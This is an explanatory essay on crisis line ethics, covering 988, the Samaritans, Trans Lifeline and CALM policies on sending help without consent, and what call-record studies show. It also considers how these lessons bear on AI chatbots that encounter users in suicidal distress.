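# Lessons from crisis line ethics for AI systems that handle distress

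## What crisis lines do and where AI now does similar work

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where people in distress can immediately reach a trained helper, who may be a volunteer or a paid worker. A caller is anyone who contacts the line, including by text or chat. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in *Preventing suicide* (2018), a guide to starting a crisis line, that more than 1,000 lines operate worldwide.

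People who run crisis lines have argued for decades about whether to send police or an ambulance without a caller's consent, how to prepare volunteers to talk with suicidal people, and what anyone may do with the records afterwards. AI chatbots now hold similar conversations, and the companies behind them have similar decisions to make. How much those companies can learn from crisis lines depends on how alike the two settings are.

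Many callers are not suicidal and ring about money, illness, loneliness or a marriage that is ending. WHO cites a US study in which 35.2% of calls came from people in a suicidal crisis, and an Australian one in which 29% of callers, when asked, reported current thoughts of harming themselves or not wanting to be alive. People who text or chat tend to be younger and more distressed than people who phone, and more of them have suicidal plans. Text services are probably the closer comparison for chatbots, since most people also type to those.

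Crisis lines talk to suicidal callers because most people who consider suicide are ambivalent about it. Lifeline International's *Policy Statement on Suicide Prevention* (2023) treats this ambivalence as central to the work, stating that many would rather live if they could find a way to deal with their problems and that a well-timed conversation can build on that wish.

### A short history

The Samaritans in Britain began on 2 November 1953, when Chad Varah, a London vicar, answered the first call to a new number for people contemplating suicide. Varah described the service as "a man willing to listen, with a base and an emergency telephone", a phrase the Samaritans still quote. Similar lines opened in Berlin in 1956, Los Angeles in 1958 and Australia in 1963.

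The US national network opened in 2005 with a ten-digit number, according to Good Morning America's *A year after the launch of 988, advocates say it's saving lives*. It was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until July 2022, when it took the number 988 and became the 988 Lifeline. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, launched a text message service in August 2013. Its *How We Started* describes a plan to use data from the start to answer the people in most danger first, even if others had texted earlier.

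Both services are now very large. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, counts 23.3 million calls, texts and chats to 988 between its launch and March 2026. Crisis Text Line reports 16 million conversations worldwide since 2013 on its page *24/7 Free Confidential Mental Health Support*.

Crisis lines have never agreed on what a helper should do. Some follow the psychotherapist Carl Rogers and offer nondirective listening, in which the helper gives support and leaves decisions to the caller. The Samaritans come close to this, telling callers on their page *Contact a Samaritan* that the volunteers' advice and opinions are not important. Other lines, including the 988 Lifeline, add structured problem-solving, with questions about risk and a plan at the end. The 988 Lifeline publishes its procedure in enough detail for readers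 to follow a contact from start to finish.

### How a contact runs

Someone who phones 988 hears a recorded menu and then hold music, according to the 988 Lifeline. Someone who texts or opens a chat accepts terms of service and fills in a short survey. The system sends a phone call to a centre near the caller's approximate location. If nobody answers within about two minutes, the call moves to a national backup centre; for texts and chats the limit is about five minutes. These details come from *Suicide Prevention* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. From July 2022 to September 2025, the average monthly wait was between 31 and 39 seconds for phone calls and between 44 seconds and more than 12 minutes for texts. In September 2025, about one phone call in ten ended before a helper answered.

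The helper greets the caller, asks whether they are safe, and then asks about suicide, a question many untrained people would avoid. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires helpers to ask it in every conversation, whatever the caller seems to want to talk about. The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages.

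Helpers must ask two questions, which they may put in their own words. One is whether the caller has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today. It includes earlier days because some people can talk about earlier thoughts before they are ready to talk about present ones. The other is whether the caller has done anything today to harm themselves. The helper needs to know this to judge whether it is safe to keep talking.

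If a caller says yes to the question about suicidal thoughts, the helper does a risk assessment, which the 988 Lifeline calls a safety assessment. It covers the caller's desire to die, intent, capability and "buffers", meaning whatever protects the caller. Helpers are supposed to let callers tell their story and then ask about anything missing, rather than read questions from a form. They try to judge whether the caller is at imminent risk, which means likely to attempt suicide very soon unless someone does something. The 988 Lifeline defines imminent risk by what the helper believes from the information gathered, so two careful helpers could disagree about the same call.

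Next, the helper and the caller work out a safety plan. Ideally, this is a written list of the caller's warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people to turn to, professionals to contact, and steps to make the surroundings safer. The caller keeps the plan to use in this crisis and in later ones.

When a caller at imminent risk will not or cannot agree to any plan, US lines may send police, an ambulance or a crisis team without the caller's consent. They have long called this "active rescue". The 988 Lifeline treats it as a last resort, and some lines elsewhere refuse to do it on principle.

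Most contacts end more quietly, with the helper summing up and perhaps making a referral, which means telling the caller about another source of help and leaving the caller to get in touch. Since 2023 the 988 Lifeline (2023) has also required its centres to follow up with people who have current suicidal thoughts. WHO cites a US study of 550 suicidal callers in which 53.8% of those who received follow-up calls said the calls had played a significant role in keeping them from killing themselves. This figure is based on the callers' own accounts and cannot show how many would have died without the calls.

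### Who answers and who pays

Volunteers answer the phones at the Samaritans and the texts at Crisis Text Line. Each Crisis Text Line volunteer passes a background check, completes training and commits to four hours a week until reaching 200 hours, according to the line's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Paid supervisors with a master's degree or comparable crisis experience oversee them. Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021) describes a supervisor watching between three and 20 live conversations on one screen and stepping in when a volunteer needs support. The 988 Lifeline is organised more loosely, as a network of more than 200 independent centres run by states, local governments and private bodies.

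Callers pay nothing, or the price of a local call. Federal and state governments fund 988, along with a small monthly charge on phone lines in the 12 states that have passed the necessary laws. This funding is not enough, and about three in four call centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey that KFF cites. Crisis Text Line relies on foundations, companies and individual donors.

Crisis lines have little reason to keep callers talking longer than they need, because other people are waiting and there are too few helpers. The Samaritans even limit callers who make 100 calls, or spend 20 hours on the phone, within 30 days.

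### "Confidential" and "anonymous"

Crisis lines use the words "anonymous" and "confidential," and callers could easily think they mean the same thing. An anonymous service doesn't require a caller's name, while a confidential one restricts who learns what the caller said. Nearly every line makes exceptions to confidentiality when someone's life is in danger. The 988 Lifeline tells callers that it does not treat the two terms as interchangeable.

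Helpers at the 988 Lifeline see a phone number, or an internet address for chats, according to the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. They also take notes. Centres must keep contact records for at least three years, and some contacts also leave a recording or transcript. The Lifeline allows identifiable information to be used to investigate a death or complaint, answer a court order, coordinate further care and, in some states, bill insurers. It also allows sharing when someone is at imminent risk of harm, when the law requires it or when the caller consents. It uses totals to report how many people make contact and how long they wait. It uses de-identified individual records to judge the quality of the service and follow trends. These records have names and other details removed so that they are hard to trace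 to a person.

Samaritans volunteers cannot see a caller's number on their phones. The Samaritans' *Privacy statement* explains that the organisation can still recognise a repeat caller through an encrypted version of the number. Crisis Text Line volunteers also know only what a texter chooses to share, but a supervisor can look up the phone number and arrange outside help.

A caller may be anonymous to the helper but still traceable by the service. Some callers know this and hold back. This is usually called deterrence, which means that people stay silent or stay away because they fear what a service will do with what they say. They may fear a police visit, or they may fear secondary use, which is any use of a conversation record for a purpose other than helping the person who wrote it.

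### Where AI comes in

The largest overlap is with general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people confide in even though nobody designed them as crisis services. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) calculated. Nearly a year later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still based its estimate of more than a million on the same data.

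For comparison, 988 has recently received up to about 700,000 contacts a month, or about 160,000 a week. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts people worldwide who show one particular sign of distress, while 988 counts contacts in one country about any kind of distress. Even so, they suggest that chatbots are more than a minor channel.

OpenAI acknowledges that its figure is uncertain. These conversations are rare, so a small change in how OpenAI measures them can change the result a lot. Its software also flags some conversations by mistake, because a stricter setting would miss too many real ones, so the 0.15% could be too high. It could also understate how many people are at risk, since it leaves out anyone who only hints.

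Crisis lines also use AI themselves, most visibly to order the queue. Nancy Lublin, the founder of Crisis Text Line, said in an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020) that an algorithm ranks incoming texters by severity before any human reads their messages. The line told Caring Magazine that it could identify more than 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages, and that it moved them to the front. This is the line's own figure, and it comes without the number of people the software moved up wrongly. Such mistakes may not matter much in a queue, because they only make somebody else wait a little longer.

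Software also scans ordinary chatbot conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have also been able to name a trusted contact, whom the company will alert if it detects a serious risk. The alert is an escalation, a step that brings in someone outside the conversation, such as a human reviewer, a relative or the police. Switching models is not an escalation, and showing the user a crisis line number is only a referral.

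Mistakes do more harm once a flag leads to an escalation, and most flags can be mistaken when few users are in danger. If 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are in danger, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who are in danger and 9,985 who are not. If the company escalated every case, about seven in eight escalations would be false alarms, meaning that the person was not in danger. These error rates are invented, but any detector that looks for something this rare faces the same problem. A crisis line has a much easier task because perhaps a third of its callers are in a suicidal crisis, and the helper can ask callers directly.

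Even the asking may not transfer. The 988 Lifeline justifies its question to every caller on the ground that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service. A student who wants help with an essay has done nothing of the kind, and a chatbot that put the question to every user would be absurd. Other differences run through the whole comparison:

| | Crisis line | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
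| Why the person came | For help with distress, often suicidal | For anything; distress may come up midway |
| Identity and location | No name needed; the service may hold a phone number, internet address or rough location | Often an account with contact details; location usually approximate |
| Human present | Yes, usually with a supervisor on call | No, unless the company brings in a reviewer |
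| Memory of past contacts | Usually little; most lines treat each contact as a single session | Varies; some products carry details from one conversation to the next |
| Records kept | Notes, sometimes recordings or transcripts; at least three years for 988 contact records | Usually the full text; storage time depends on the company and the user's settings |
| Source of income | Public money, donations, phone charges in some US states | Subscriptions, business customers, advertising on some products |

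## Arguments and written policies on sending help without consent

Crisis lines disagree most about what to do when a caller is likely to die and does not want help. The Samaritans usually leave the decision to the caller. The 988 Lifeline requires its centres to send help as a last resort. Trans Lifeline, a US crisis line run by and for transgender people, sends help only if the caller agrees. All three want to prevent suicide, so they disagree about facts as well as about rights.

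### The Samaritans: the caller decides

The Samaritans hold that people have a right to find their own solutions, and that telling them what to do takes responsibility away from them. Samaritans' *Our mission vision and values* also gives a practical reason for confidentiality, that people who feel safe are more likely to be open about their feelings. Mishara and Weisstub (2024) write in *Moral Dilemmas in Helpline Rescue Policies* that the Samaritans therefore respect a caller's right to decide to die by suicide. Mishara, a psychologist, also helped to write the rival US policy, so he is not a neutral judge of the two.

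The Samaritans currently list eight exceptions to confidentiality. Volunteers may pass on information if the caller agrees, if a court or national law requires it, or if they hear of terrorism, a bomb or a threat to life. They may also pass it on if a caller attacks or threatens a Samaritan, deliberately keeps other people from using the service, or plans something that could seriously injure a third person. When a third person is in danger, the Samaritans will call the emergency services with or without the caller's consent. Another exception covers identifiable children and "adults at risk". The Samaritans will also call an ambulance for a caller who appears unable to make rational decisions.

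For most suicidal adults, only the exception about rational decisions matters. Most are not "adults at risk", which *Learn about our Safeguarding Policy* (Watts, 2023) defines as people who need care or support, are experiencing abuse or at risk of it, and cannot protect themselves from it because of that need. The Samaritans give three examples of adults who may be unable to decide about their own safety: those who do not understand the risks, those who cannot remember their situation, and those who lose consciousness during the call.

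So a clear-headed adult who has begun an attempt and refuses an ambulance would normally not get one. If the caller then passes out, the volunteer may call for help, but only if the caller has already given identifying details. Volunteers cannot see phone numbers, and the Samaritans tell callers that they can choose what to share. In practice, this lets callers decide in advance whether an ambulance could reach them.

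The Samaritans contact outside services fairly often. Their *Our principles*, part of a review of a single year's work, reports that volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns about callers and that the organisation contacted a service such as the police or an ambulance 1,198 times. The figures don't show how often the Samaritans override a refusal, because they combine cases where the caller agreed with cases where the caller did not, and suicide with abuse. The Samaritans also revised their policies on confidentiality and self-determination that year.

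Other organisations called Samaritans have different policies. The Samaritans Hong Kong promise absolute confidentiality whatever the caller's age or state of mind. But a Massachusetts Samaritans organisation that answers 988 calls reserves the right, in its *24/7 Helpline FAQ*, to break confidentiality when someone appears to be at imminent risk of death and every effort to agree on a way to keep them safe has failed.

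CALM, another British crisis line, takes a middle position. Under its *Helpline confidentiality policy*, helpers send help without consent only if they understand that a person is carrying out a suicide plan at that moment, not just stating an intention to die later, and the person has already disclosed what the emergency services would need to know.

### The US Lifeline: help as a last resort

The US network had no common rule for its first years. Its committees approved one in January 2008, and it became binding on 31 January 2012. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) gives the reasons, including variation among four centres, which had sent emergency services on between 0.5% and 8.5% of their calls.

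Mishara and colleagues listened silently to 2,611 calls at 16 centres in 2003 and 2004. In 33 of the calls, a suicide attempt was obviously under way. Helpers sent emergency services in six of these, and eight other callers changed their minds. Nine callers refused help, and the helpers appeared to accept the refusal. In the remaining ten, the helper did not try to stop the caller or send help. One caller grew incoherent over an hour and apparently lost consciousness. The helper, who does not seem to have understood what was happening, told her to call back later and hung up.

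The researchers had promised the callers confidentiality, but after hearing two calls in which someone might have died with no sign of a rescue, they asked their ethics committee for permission to alert the emergency services themselves. They could not verify what callers said or find out what happened afterwards. Still, their results explain why the Lifeline wanted a rule that gave individual helpers less discretion.

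Draper, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline who are at imminent risk of suicide*, give the policy's aims as a clear definition of imminent risk, practice that reflected evidence and field experience, and one approach for all centres. A centre did not have to share the network's values, but it had to follow the rules to remain a member. The rules set out the following order:

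1. The helper judges whether the caller is at imminent risk. Helpers may conclude this when a caller states both a desire and an intent to die and is capable of acting on them. They may also rely on a report from someone they believe, such as a relative.
2. The helper practises "active engagement", which means building enough trust for the two of them to agree on how to reduce the danger. The Lifeline contrasts this with "passive" behaviour that lets callers reach their own conclusions about what to do. The Samaritans would recognise their own method in that description.
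3. The helper looks for the least invasive step that would keep the caller safe. The caller might agree to do something that reduces the danger at once, to let a partner or friend step in, or to join a three-way call with a therapist. A mobile crisis team might visit, or someone might take the caller to an emergency room. The Lifeline recommends a police visit only when there is no less invasive way to find out whether the caller is safe.
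4. If the caller is still at imminent risk and still unwilling or unable to act, the helper must start "active rescue".

The 2012 policy allowed helpers to depart from this order when an attempt was already in progress, meaning that the caller had done something that was intended to cause death and could do so. Helpers then had to get medical care to the caller as soon as possible. They were supposed to seek consent where they reasonably could, but centres could not require consent before sending care.

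To make dispatch workable, the rest of the policy required centres to have a supervisor available at all hours and a way to identify the caller's number or location during the call. Centres also had to check that the emergency services had reached the caller, because at one New York centre nearly a third of the callers for whom it requested a rescue were neither seen nor taken anywhere.

### What later revisions changed

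The network replaced the policy in December 2022. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) changed the phrase "active rescue" to "involuntary emergency service intervention". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, an activist and former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

Stohlmann-Rainey was right about the policy's central requirement, since a centre must still request help, with or without consent, for a caller at imminent risk who will not or cannot act. The revision made larger changes to the procedures around that decision. A supervisor must now review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. Centres must identify local alternatives, such as mobile crisis teams, and seek formal agreements with those teams. The general duty to try the least invasive step first now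 also covers suicide attempts in progress, which the 2012 policy treated separately.

The 988 Lifeline again kept the core of the policy when it revised it in June 2024, but the accompanying guide now defines consent more carefully. A dispatch counts as voluntary only if the caller asked for it or worked with the helper on it without coercion. A helper who says "agree to an ambulance or I will send one anyway" has presumably not obtained consent in this sense. The form for reviewing a dispatch also includes a question about whether staff looked for a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which people with a mental illness state before a crisis how they want to be treated.

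The 988 Lifeline network has changed most in what it admits about the police. In its statement on why helpers sometimes involve them, the network calls the value of a police response for suicide prevention questionable (988 Lifeline, 2024). Vibrant Emotional Health (2022), the nonprofit that runs the network, had already said so in an earlier version. Helpers must now learn that police officers carry weapons and that their encounters with people in distress can end in injury or death. Training must also cover discrimination against people of colour, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, the trauma and shame that a forced intervention can cause, and the bills for an ambulance or a hospital stay.

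The network still permits police involvement. It expects helpers to contact the emergency services only when danger is imminent or under way and they cannot agree with the caller on a less invasive option. A centre with no alternative to 911 nearby must document its efforts to get one created, but this does not help people who call before one exists.

### Trans Lifeline: no dispatch without consent

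In *The Problem With 988* (2024), Trans Lifeline draws the opposite conclusion from much the same list of harms. The paper, which relies mainly on the experiences of people who have sought help, argues that the 988 Lifeline has made non-consensual interventions part of the system. It calls for an end to them and for crisis care based on consent.

Trans Lifeline's objections to sending help without consent go beyond the danger of the visit itself. In *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers*, it argues that most lines do not tell callers clearly what the line may do, that helpers resort to force too readily, and that callers trust crisis lines less as a result. It expects the greatest harm to fall on trans people, people of colour, minors, undocumented migrants and people with mental health disabilities. A police visit might reveal to a family that a teenager is trans, or expose a migrant to deportation.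 Sending an ambulance instead is less threatening, but it does not remove either risk.

Trans Lifeline also claims that research has shown that forced interventions increase suicidality, and that dozens of these interventions end in death every year. Its campaign statement cites no study for either claim. The argument about trust does not depend on them. If enough people stay silent because they fear the police, a line's policy could lead to more deaths than it prevents, even if no visit ever hurt anyone.

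A crisis line that won't send help without a caller's consent accepts that some callers may die who would have lived if somebody had come, while the 988 Lifeline accepts that it will sometimes send police to people who would have lived anyway. Neither line can tell how often its mistake occurs.

### Moralist, libertarian and relativist premises

Mishara and Weisstub's *Ethical Perspectives to Guide Decision-Making* (2024) traces policies on sending help without consent to three broad positions on suicide. One is the moralist position that suicide is wrong and that there is a general duty to protect life. Some moralists appeal to God, and others to Immanuel Kant's view that people have a duty to preserve their own lives or to Aristotle's view that suicide wrongs the community.

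A libertarian in this sense believes that each person may decide whether to go on living and that nobody else has a specific obligation to intervene. A relativist believes that the obligation depends on the circumstances or the consequences. The Stoics, for instance, accepted suicide after careful thought in unbearable conditions but condemned rash suicide. Mishara and Weisstub suspect that much of the public is relativist, since people tend to judge the suicide of a dying patient differently from that of a healthy young person.

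According to the paper, these positions rarely occur in a pure form, and the written policies also combine them. The Samaritans start from a nearly libertarian premise but make an exception for callers who cannot decide for themselves, which is a judgement about circumstances. The US policy is most moralist about attempts in progress and more relativist in its guidance to weigh the caller's wishes and find the least invasive step.

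A moralist need not favour dispatch. Someone who thinks that saving lives matters above all should care about the people who never call because they fear a police visit, and might refuse to dispatch for that reason. A libertarian might accept dispatch for a caller who agreed to it while well. People who share a premise can reach opposite policies because they disagree about the effects of dispatch.

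Human rights law leaves the question open too. Lifeline International's *Suicide Prevention is a Human Right* (2025) quotes the UN Human Rights Committee, which asks states to take adequate measures to prevent suicide "without violating their other Covenant obligations", so both supporters and opponents of dispatch can cite it. Arguments from ordinary law don't settle it either. Mishara and Weisstub discuss the legal scholar Ernest Weinrib, who argued in 1980 for a duty of "easy rescue" in emergencies, where the rescuer can help without inconvenience. Dispatch is easy for the helper, but Weinrib's test doesn't account for the difficulty it causes the person who did not ask for it.

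### Testing the arguments

The simplest argument for sending help without consent is that suicidal crises often pass. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* describes the suicidal process as changeable, with acute periods of limited duration. Someone who survives the night may be glad of it the next day. This is a strong reason to send help when an attempt has already begun and waiting could be fatal. When no attempt has begun, it is also a reason to stay on the line, because talking may help the caller get through the acute period. Some of the people police visit would also have got through the crisis without them.

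The 988 Lifeline also argues that suicidal distress can narrow a person's thinking until they no longer see other ways to reduce their pain, and that psychosis or substance use may further impair their judgement. The Samaritans accept part of this, since they will call an ambulance for someone who cannot decide, but they look for signs of incapacity in the particular caller. Under the US policy, a helper who thinks the risk is imminent can override a lucid refusal as readily as a confused one.

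Lucid refusals of help may be rare. Mishara and Weisstub report that up to 90% of people who die by suicide in Western countries have a diagnosable mental disorder, and they conclude that rational suicide is rare if it exists at all. But a diagnosis alone does not make someone unable to decide about their own care. Mishara has also argued that severe suffering makes a rational decision less likely. That argument is too broad, because if suffering disqualifies people from choosing death, it disqualifies everyone with a serious reason to consider it. Mishara himself points out that people choose careers and spouses more by emotion than by reason, and society does not take those choices away from them.

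An advance directive partly solves the problem of whether to send help without consent, because the helper can follow a decision the caller made earlier, when calmer. But few callers are likely to have one, and a helper on the phone may be unable to check it.

Another argument appeals to ambivalence. The 988 Lifeline reasons that someone who contacts a suicide prevention service must have some wish to live. This is plausible and a good reason to keep talking, but it is a much weaker reason to send the police, because someone can want to talk without wanting a stranger at the door. The inference would be stronger if callers knew the policy and called anyway, but Trans Lifeline complains that most of them are not told clearly. A line could fix this by announcing its rule at the start of each call. It would then have better grounds for thinking that its callers accept the rule, though fewer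 people might call.

The argument from ambivalence transfers even less well to a general chatbot, whose users did not go there for crisis help.

Opponents of dispatch mainly object to the harm that force can do. A supporter can reply that death is permanent and most of these harms are not, or that services should send better responders. Both replies have some merit. A mobile crisis team is probably less frightening than an armed officer, but many places have no such team, and any visit can still cause trouble for the caller at home. The comparison with death also assumes that the caller would have died without help. Mishara and Weisstub acknowledge that even the best tools for predicting suicidal behaviour wrongly flag many people, who would bear the harm of a dispatch and benefit little from it.

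A policy that people know about may also change who calls and what they say. The Samaritans base their promise of confidentiality on this idea. Testimony from callers suggests that some fear being sent help without their consent, though it cannot show how common this fear is. Other people, particularly worried relatives, may call because a line will send help, and a full count of the policy's effects would include them. Keeping the policy quiet might deter fewer callers for a while, but they would disclose things without knowing what could follow, and the first to find out would have good reason to warn others.

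### A small model

It is possible to put the last two disputes into one sum. Suppose that a crisis line makes D dispatches without consent in a year. Each has a chance p of averting a death and does an average harm H. The policy deters N people from calling or speaking openly, with an average loss of V for each. The net value of the policy, in units of one death averted, is then:

D(p − H) − NV

In an invented example, a line makes 1,000 dispatches and one in 50 averts a death, so p = 0.02. H is 0.005, meaning the harm of 200 dispatches equals one death. V is 0.002, meaning the line would have averted one death for every 500 people it deterred. The dispatches are then worth 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 15. If the policy deters 5,000 people, the loss is 10, for a net gain of 5. If it deters 10,000, the loss is 20, for a net loss of 5. It breaks even at 7,500 people deterred, or 7.5 for every dispatch.

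Small changes in the other numbers matter just as much:

| Invented case, with D = 1,000 and H = 0.005 | p | V | N | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people deterred | 0.02 | 0.002 | 5,000 | +5 |
| More people deterred | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10,000 | −5 |
| Dispatch works half as often | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5,000 | −5 |
| Each deterred person loses half as much | 0.02 | 0.001 | 10,000 | +5 |

Only D is easy to measure, because a line can count its own dispatches. Nobody knows p, because measuring it would mean comparing callers who got a dispatch with equally endangered callers who did not, and a line can hardly decide at random whom to rescue. H depends partly on evidence and partly on values, since someone has to decide how much trauma or debt equals one death. N is perhaps the hardest to measure, because people who never call leave no record. V depends on how much good the conversations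 that never took place would have done.

The average p can also hide differences between callers. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 dispatches go to people with an attempt in progress and avert a death 8% of the time, while the other 800 avert one only 0.5% of the time. The average is still 2%, but the first 200 produce the entire net benefit of 15, and the other 800 do as much harm as good even before counting deterrence. On these numbers, the line should keep the first 200 dispatches and drop the other 800, which would bring its policy close to CALM's rule. Different numbers could justify a broader policy, but a line would need to know p for each group to show that.

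A committed libertarian would reject the sum altogether, because it gives no weight to the refusal itself. If someone lucidly refuses help, is sent it anyway and survives, the sum counts that as a success, however much they resent the intervention. One could add a penalty for each overridden refusal, but choosing its size would raise the same moral disagreement.

N could be very large for an AI company. If 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate stopped mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, that would be 12,000 people in the first week. Whether this would be a loss depends on V, which is even less certain for a chatbot than for a crisis line. If the conversations help people, their silence could lead to deaths. If some conversations do harm, V could be negative for those users, and a policy that led them to a human helper instead might unintentionally benefit them.

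## What call records show about emergency dispatch

Researchers know roughly how often US crisis lines send emergency services, but very little about how many deaths this prevents. The most detailed data come from February to September 2012, just after the Lifeline's rule on imminent risk became binding. Gould, Lake and colleagues, in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), asked helpers at eight US centres to fill in a four-page form after every call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. They received 491 forms from 132 helpers. They did not define imminent risk, so that they could see how centres applied the Lifeline's policy on their own.

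### Callers at imminent risk

Helpers got the caller to cooperate in staying safe on 76.4% of the calls. On 43.6% of calls, the caller did something to reduce the danger immediately, such as working on a safety plan. Callers also agreed to a follow-up call (28.9%) or let another person help keep them safe (25.5%).

Helpers sent police or an ambulance on about 43% of the calls. They did so with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of calls and without it on 24.6%. These categories overlap, and on 35 calls the helper recorded both some cooperation and some step taken without consent. On 39.1% of the calls, the helper thought the danger had fallen enough by the end that emergency services weren't needed.

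A suicide attempt was in progress on 99 of the calls, and helpers sent emergency services on 76.8% of those. An earlier study by Gould's group, from before the policy, found a rate of 37.9% among callers who had just done something to kill themselves. Comparing two separate studies can't prove that the policy caused the rise, but the rise is large and is what the policy was meant to achieve.

Only 47 of the 121 dispatches without consent were for attempts in progress. The other 74 went to callers who, as far as the helper knew, had not begun an attempt. A rule like CALM's, which allows dispatch without consent only when someone is carrying out a plan, would have prevented most of those 74 dispatches. Nobody knows how many of these callers would have died without dispatch.

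### Four profiles

Gould and colleagues then looked for types of call, using latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts cases into groups with similar answers. They applied it to the helpers' ratings of each caller's risk and protective factors, and four groups fitted the data best:

| Profile | Share of calls | Caller cooperated | Helper acted without consent | Danger fell enough to avoid a dispatch |
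|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, fairly engaged | 49.5% | 75.3% | 32.1% | 34.6% |
| Lowest risk, most engaged | 21.4% | 92.4% | 8.6% | 76.2% |
| Moderate to high risk, less engaged | 18.3% | 68.9% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Highest risk, least engaged | 10.8% | 62.3% | 35.8% | 15.1% |

The column on acting without consent includes a few milder steps, such as bringing in a relative or a mobile crisis team.

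Even in the "lowest risk" group, 83.8% of callers had expressed an intent to die. They differed from the other callers mainly in their reasons for living, which helpers rated as substantial for 81% of them, compared with about 10% of the largest group.

In the smallest group, more than a third of the callers had an attempt in progress, and the helpers knew very little about most of them. On 98% of these calls, the helper could not say whether the caller felt trapped. Even so, helpers acted without consent at about the same rate in this group, the largest group and the moderate-to-high-risk group (32% to 36% of the time). They did so much less often only with the callers who had the most to live for, who were also the easiest to talk to.

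Whether a caller is engaged seems to matter a great deal to whether helpers act without consent. They did so on 18.2% of calls with engaged callers and 53.7% of other calls. The link held when the researchers allowed for several other factors, including whether an attempt was in progress, and they take it as support for the Lifeline's emphasis on building good contact. That is plausible, but helpers rated engagement after the call, so knowing how it ended may have influenced their ratings. Callers who are less set on dying may also be more willing to talk.

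### Which helpers sent help

Volunteers acted without consent on 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Volunteers also worked fewer hours, averaging 6.6 a week compared with 28.5 for paid staff. Each extra hour worked per week was associated with 2% lower odds of acting without consent. Volunteering and short hours overlapped so much that the researchers could not separate their effects.

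Helpers' education, professional licences and years of experience made no detectable difference. Neither did two kinds of suicide prevention training, but nearly every helper had completed at least one, so there were few helpers without training to compare them with.

The volunteers do not seem to have had more dangerous callers, since callers' profiles were unrelated to the traits of the helper who answered. So the same caller might have got a police visit from one helper and a safety plan from another. We cannot tell from the forms which helper would have been right. People who answer crisis calls all week may have learned to manage danger without the police, or they may have grown too used to danger. Some evidence supports the first explanation. On 188 of the 192 calls where the helper thought the danger had fallen enough to avoid dispatch, the caller had agreed to some less invasive step,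 so these helpers were not just letting people go.

### Calls about someone else

Many people call because they are worried about a friend or relative. The helper then has to judge the risk to someone who is not on the line and cannot consent. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, collected reports on 172 such calls in which the helper believed that the person the caller was worried about was at imminent risk. Thirty paid helpers at six centres had answered these calls between December 2016 and October 2018.

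Either the helper or the caller contacted emergency services on 58.1% of these calls. The caller did so on 57 calls and the helper on 45, including two calls on which both did. This rate is better compared with the 43% of direct calls that led to any dispatch than with the 24.6% in the earlier study, which covers only dispatches that the person at risk had not agreed to. A somewhat higher rate is unsurprising because a helper cannot calm someone who is not on the call. Helpers contacted the person at risk directly on only 2.3% of the calls.

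Emergency services became involved more often when the call was about a friend (71.4% of calls) than when it was about a family member (42.5%). Relatives who called were much more likely than friends to have learned of the danger face to face, and someone in the same house can keep watch or drive the person to a hospital.

Somebody contacted emergency services on 80.6% of calls in which an attempt was in progress, and on 36.5% of calls in which the helper could rule one out. When the helper could not tell, the rate was 66.7%, much closer to the rate for a known attempt. Sending help may well be right when someone's life could be in danger, but it also means that a service with less information will tend to send help more often, including to people who do not need it.

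### Two dispatch rates that people confuse

The 988 Lifeline has long said that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services, yet helpers send them to nearly half of callers at imminent risk. Both figures can be right because callers at imminent risk make up a small share of all callers.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) gives the latest detailed figures for both. Drapeau is the research director at Vibrant, which runs the network. Centres that reported to Vibrant between October 2019 and September 2023 answered 1,968,317 calls and recorded 38,759 dispatches, or 2.0%. They classed 66,209 calls as being at imminent risk. As a share of that number, dispatches with consent came to 25.3%, dispatches without consent to 24.8%, and dispatches where the emergency services could not find the person to 8.4%. The records do not separate this last group by consent.

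About 3.4% of all calls involved imminent risk, and about a quarter of those led to a dispatch known to be without consent, or about 0.8% of all calls. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police* rounded this to 1%. Someone who calls 988 about loneliness therefore has very little reason to expect the police, but a caller whom the helper believes to be at imminent risk has about a one in four chance of an unwanted visit.

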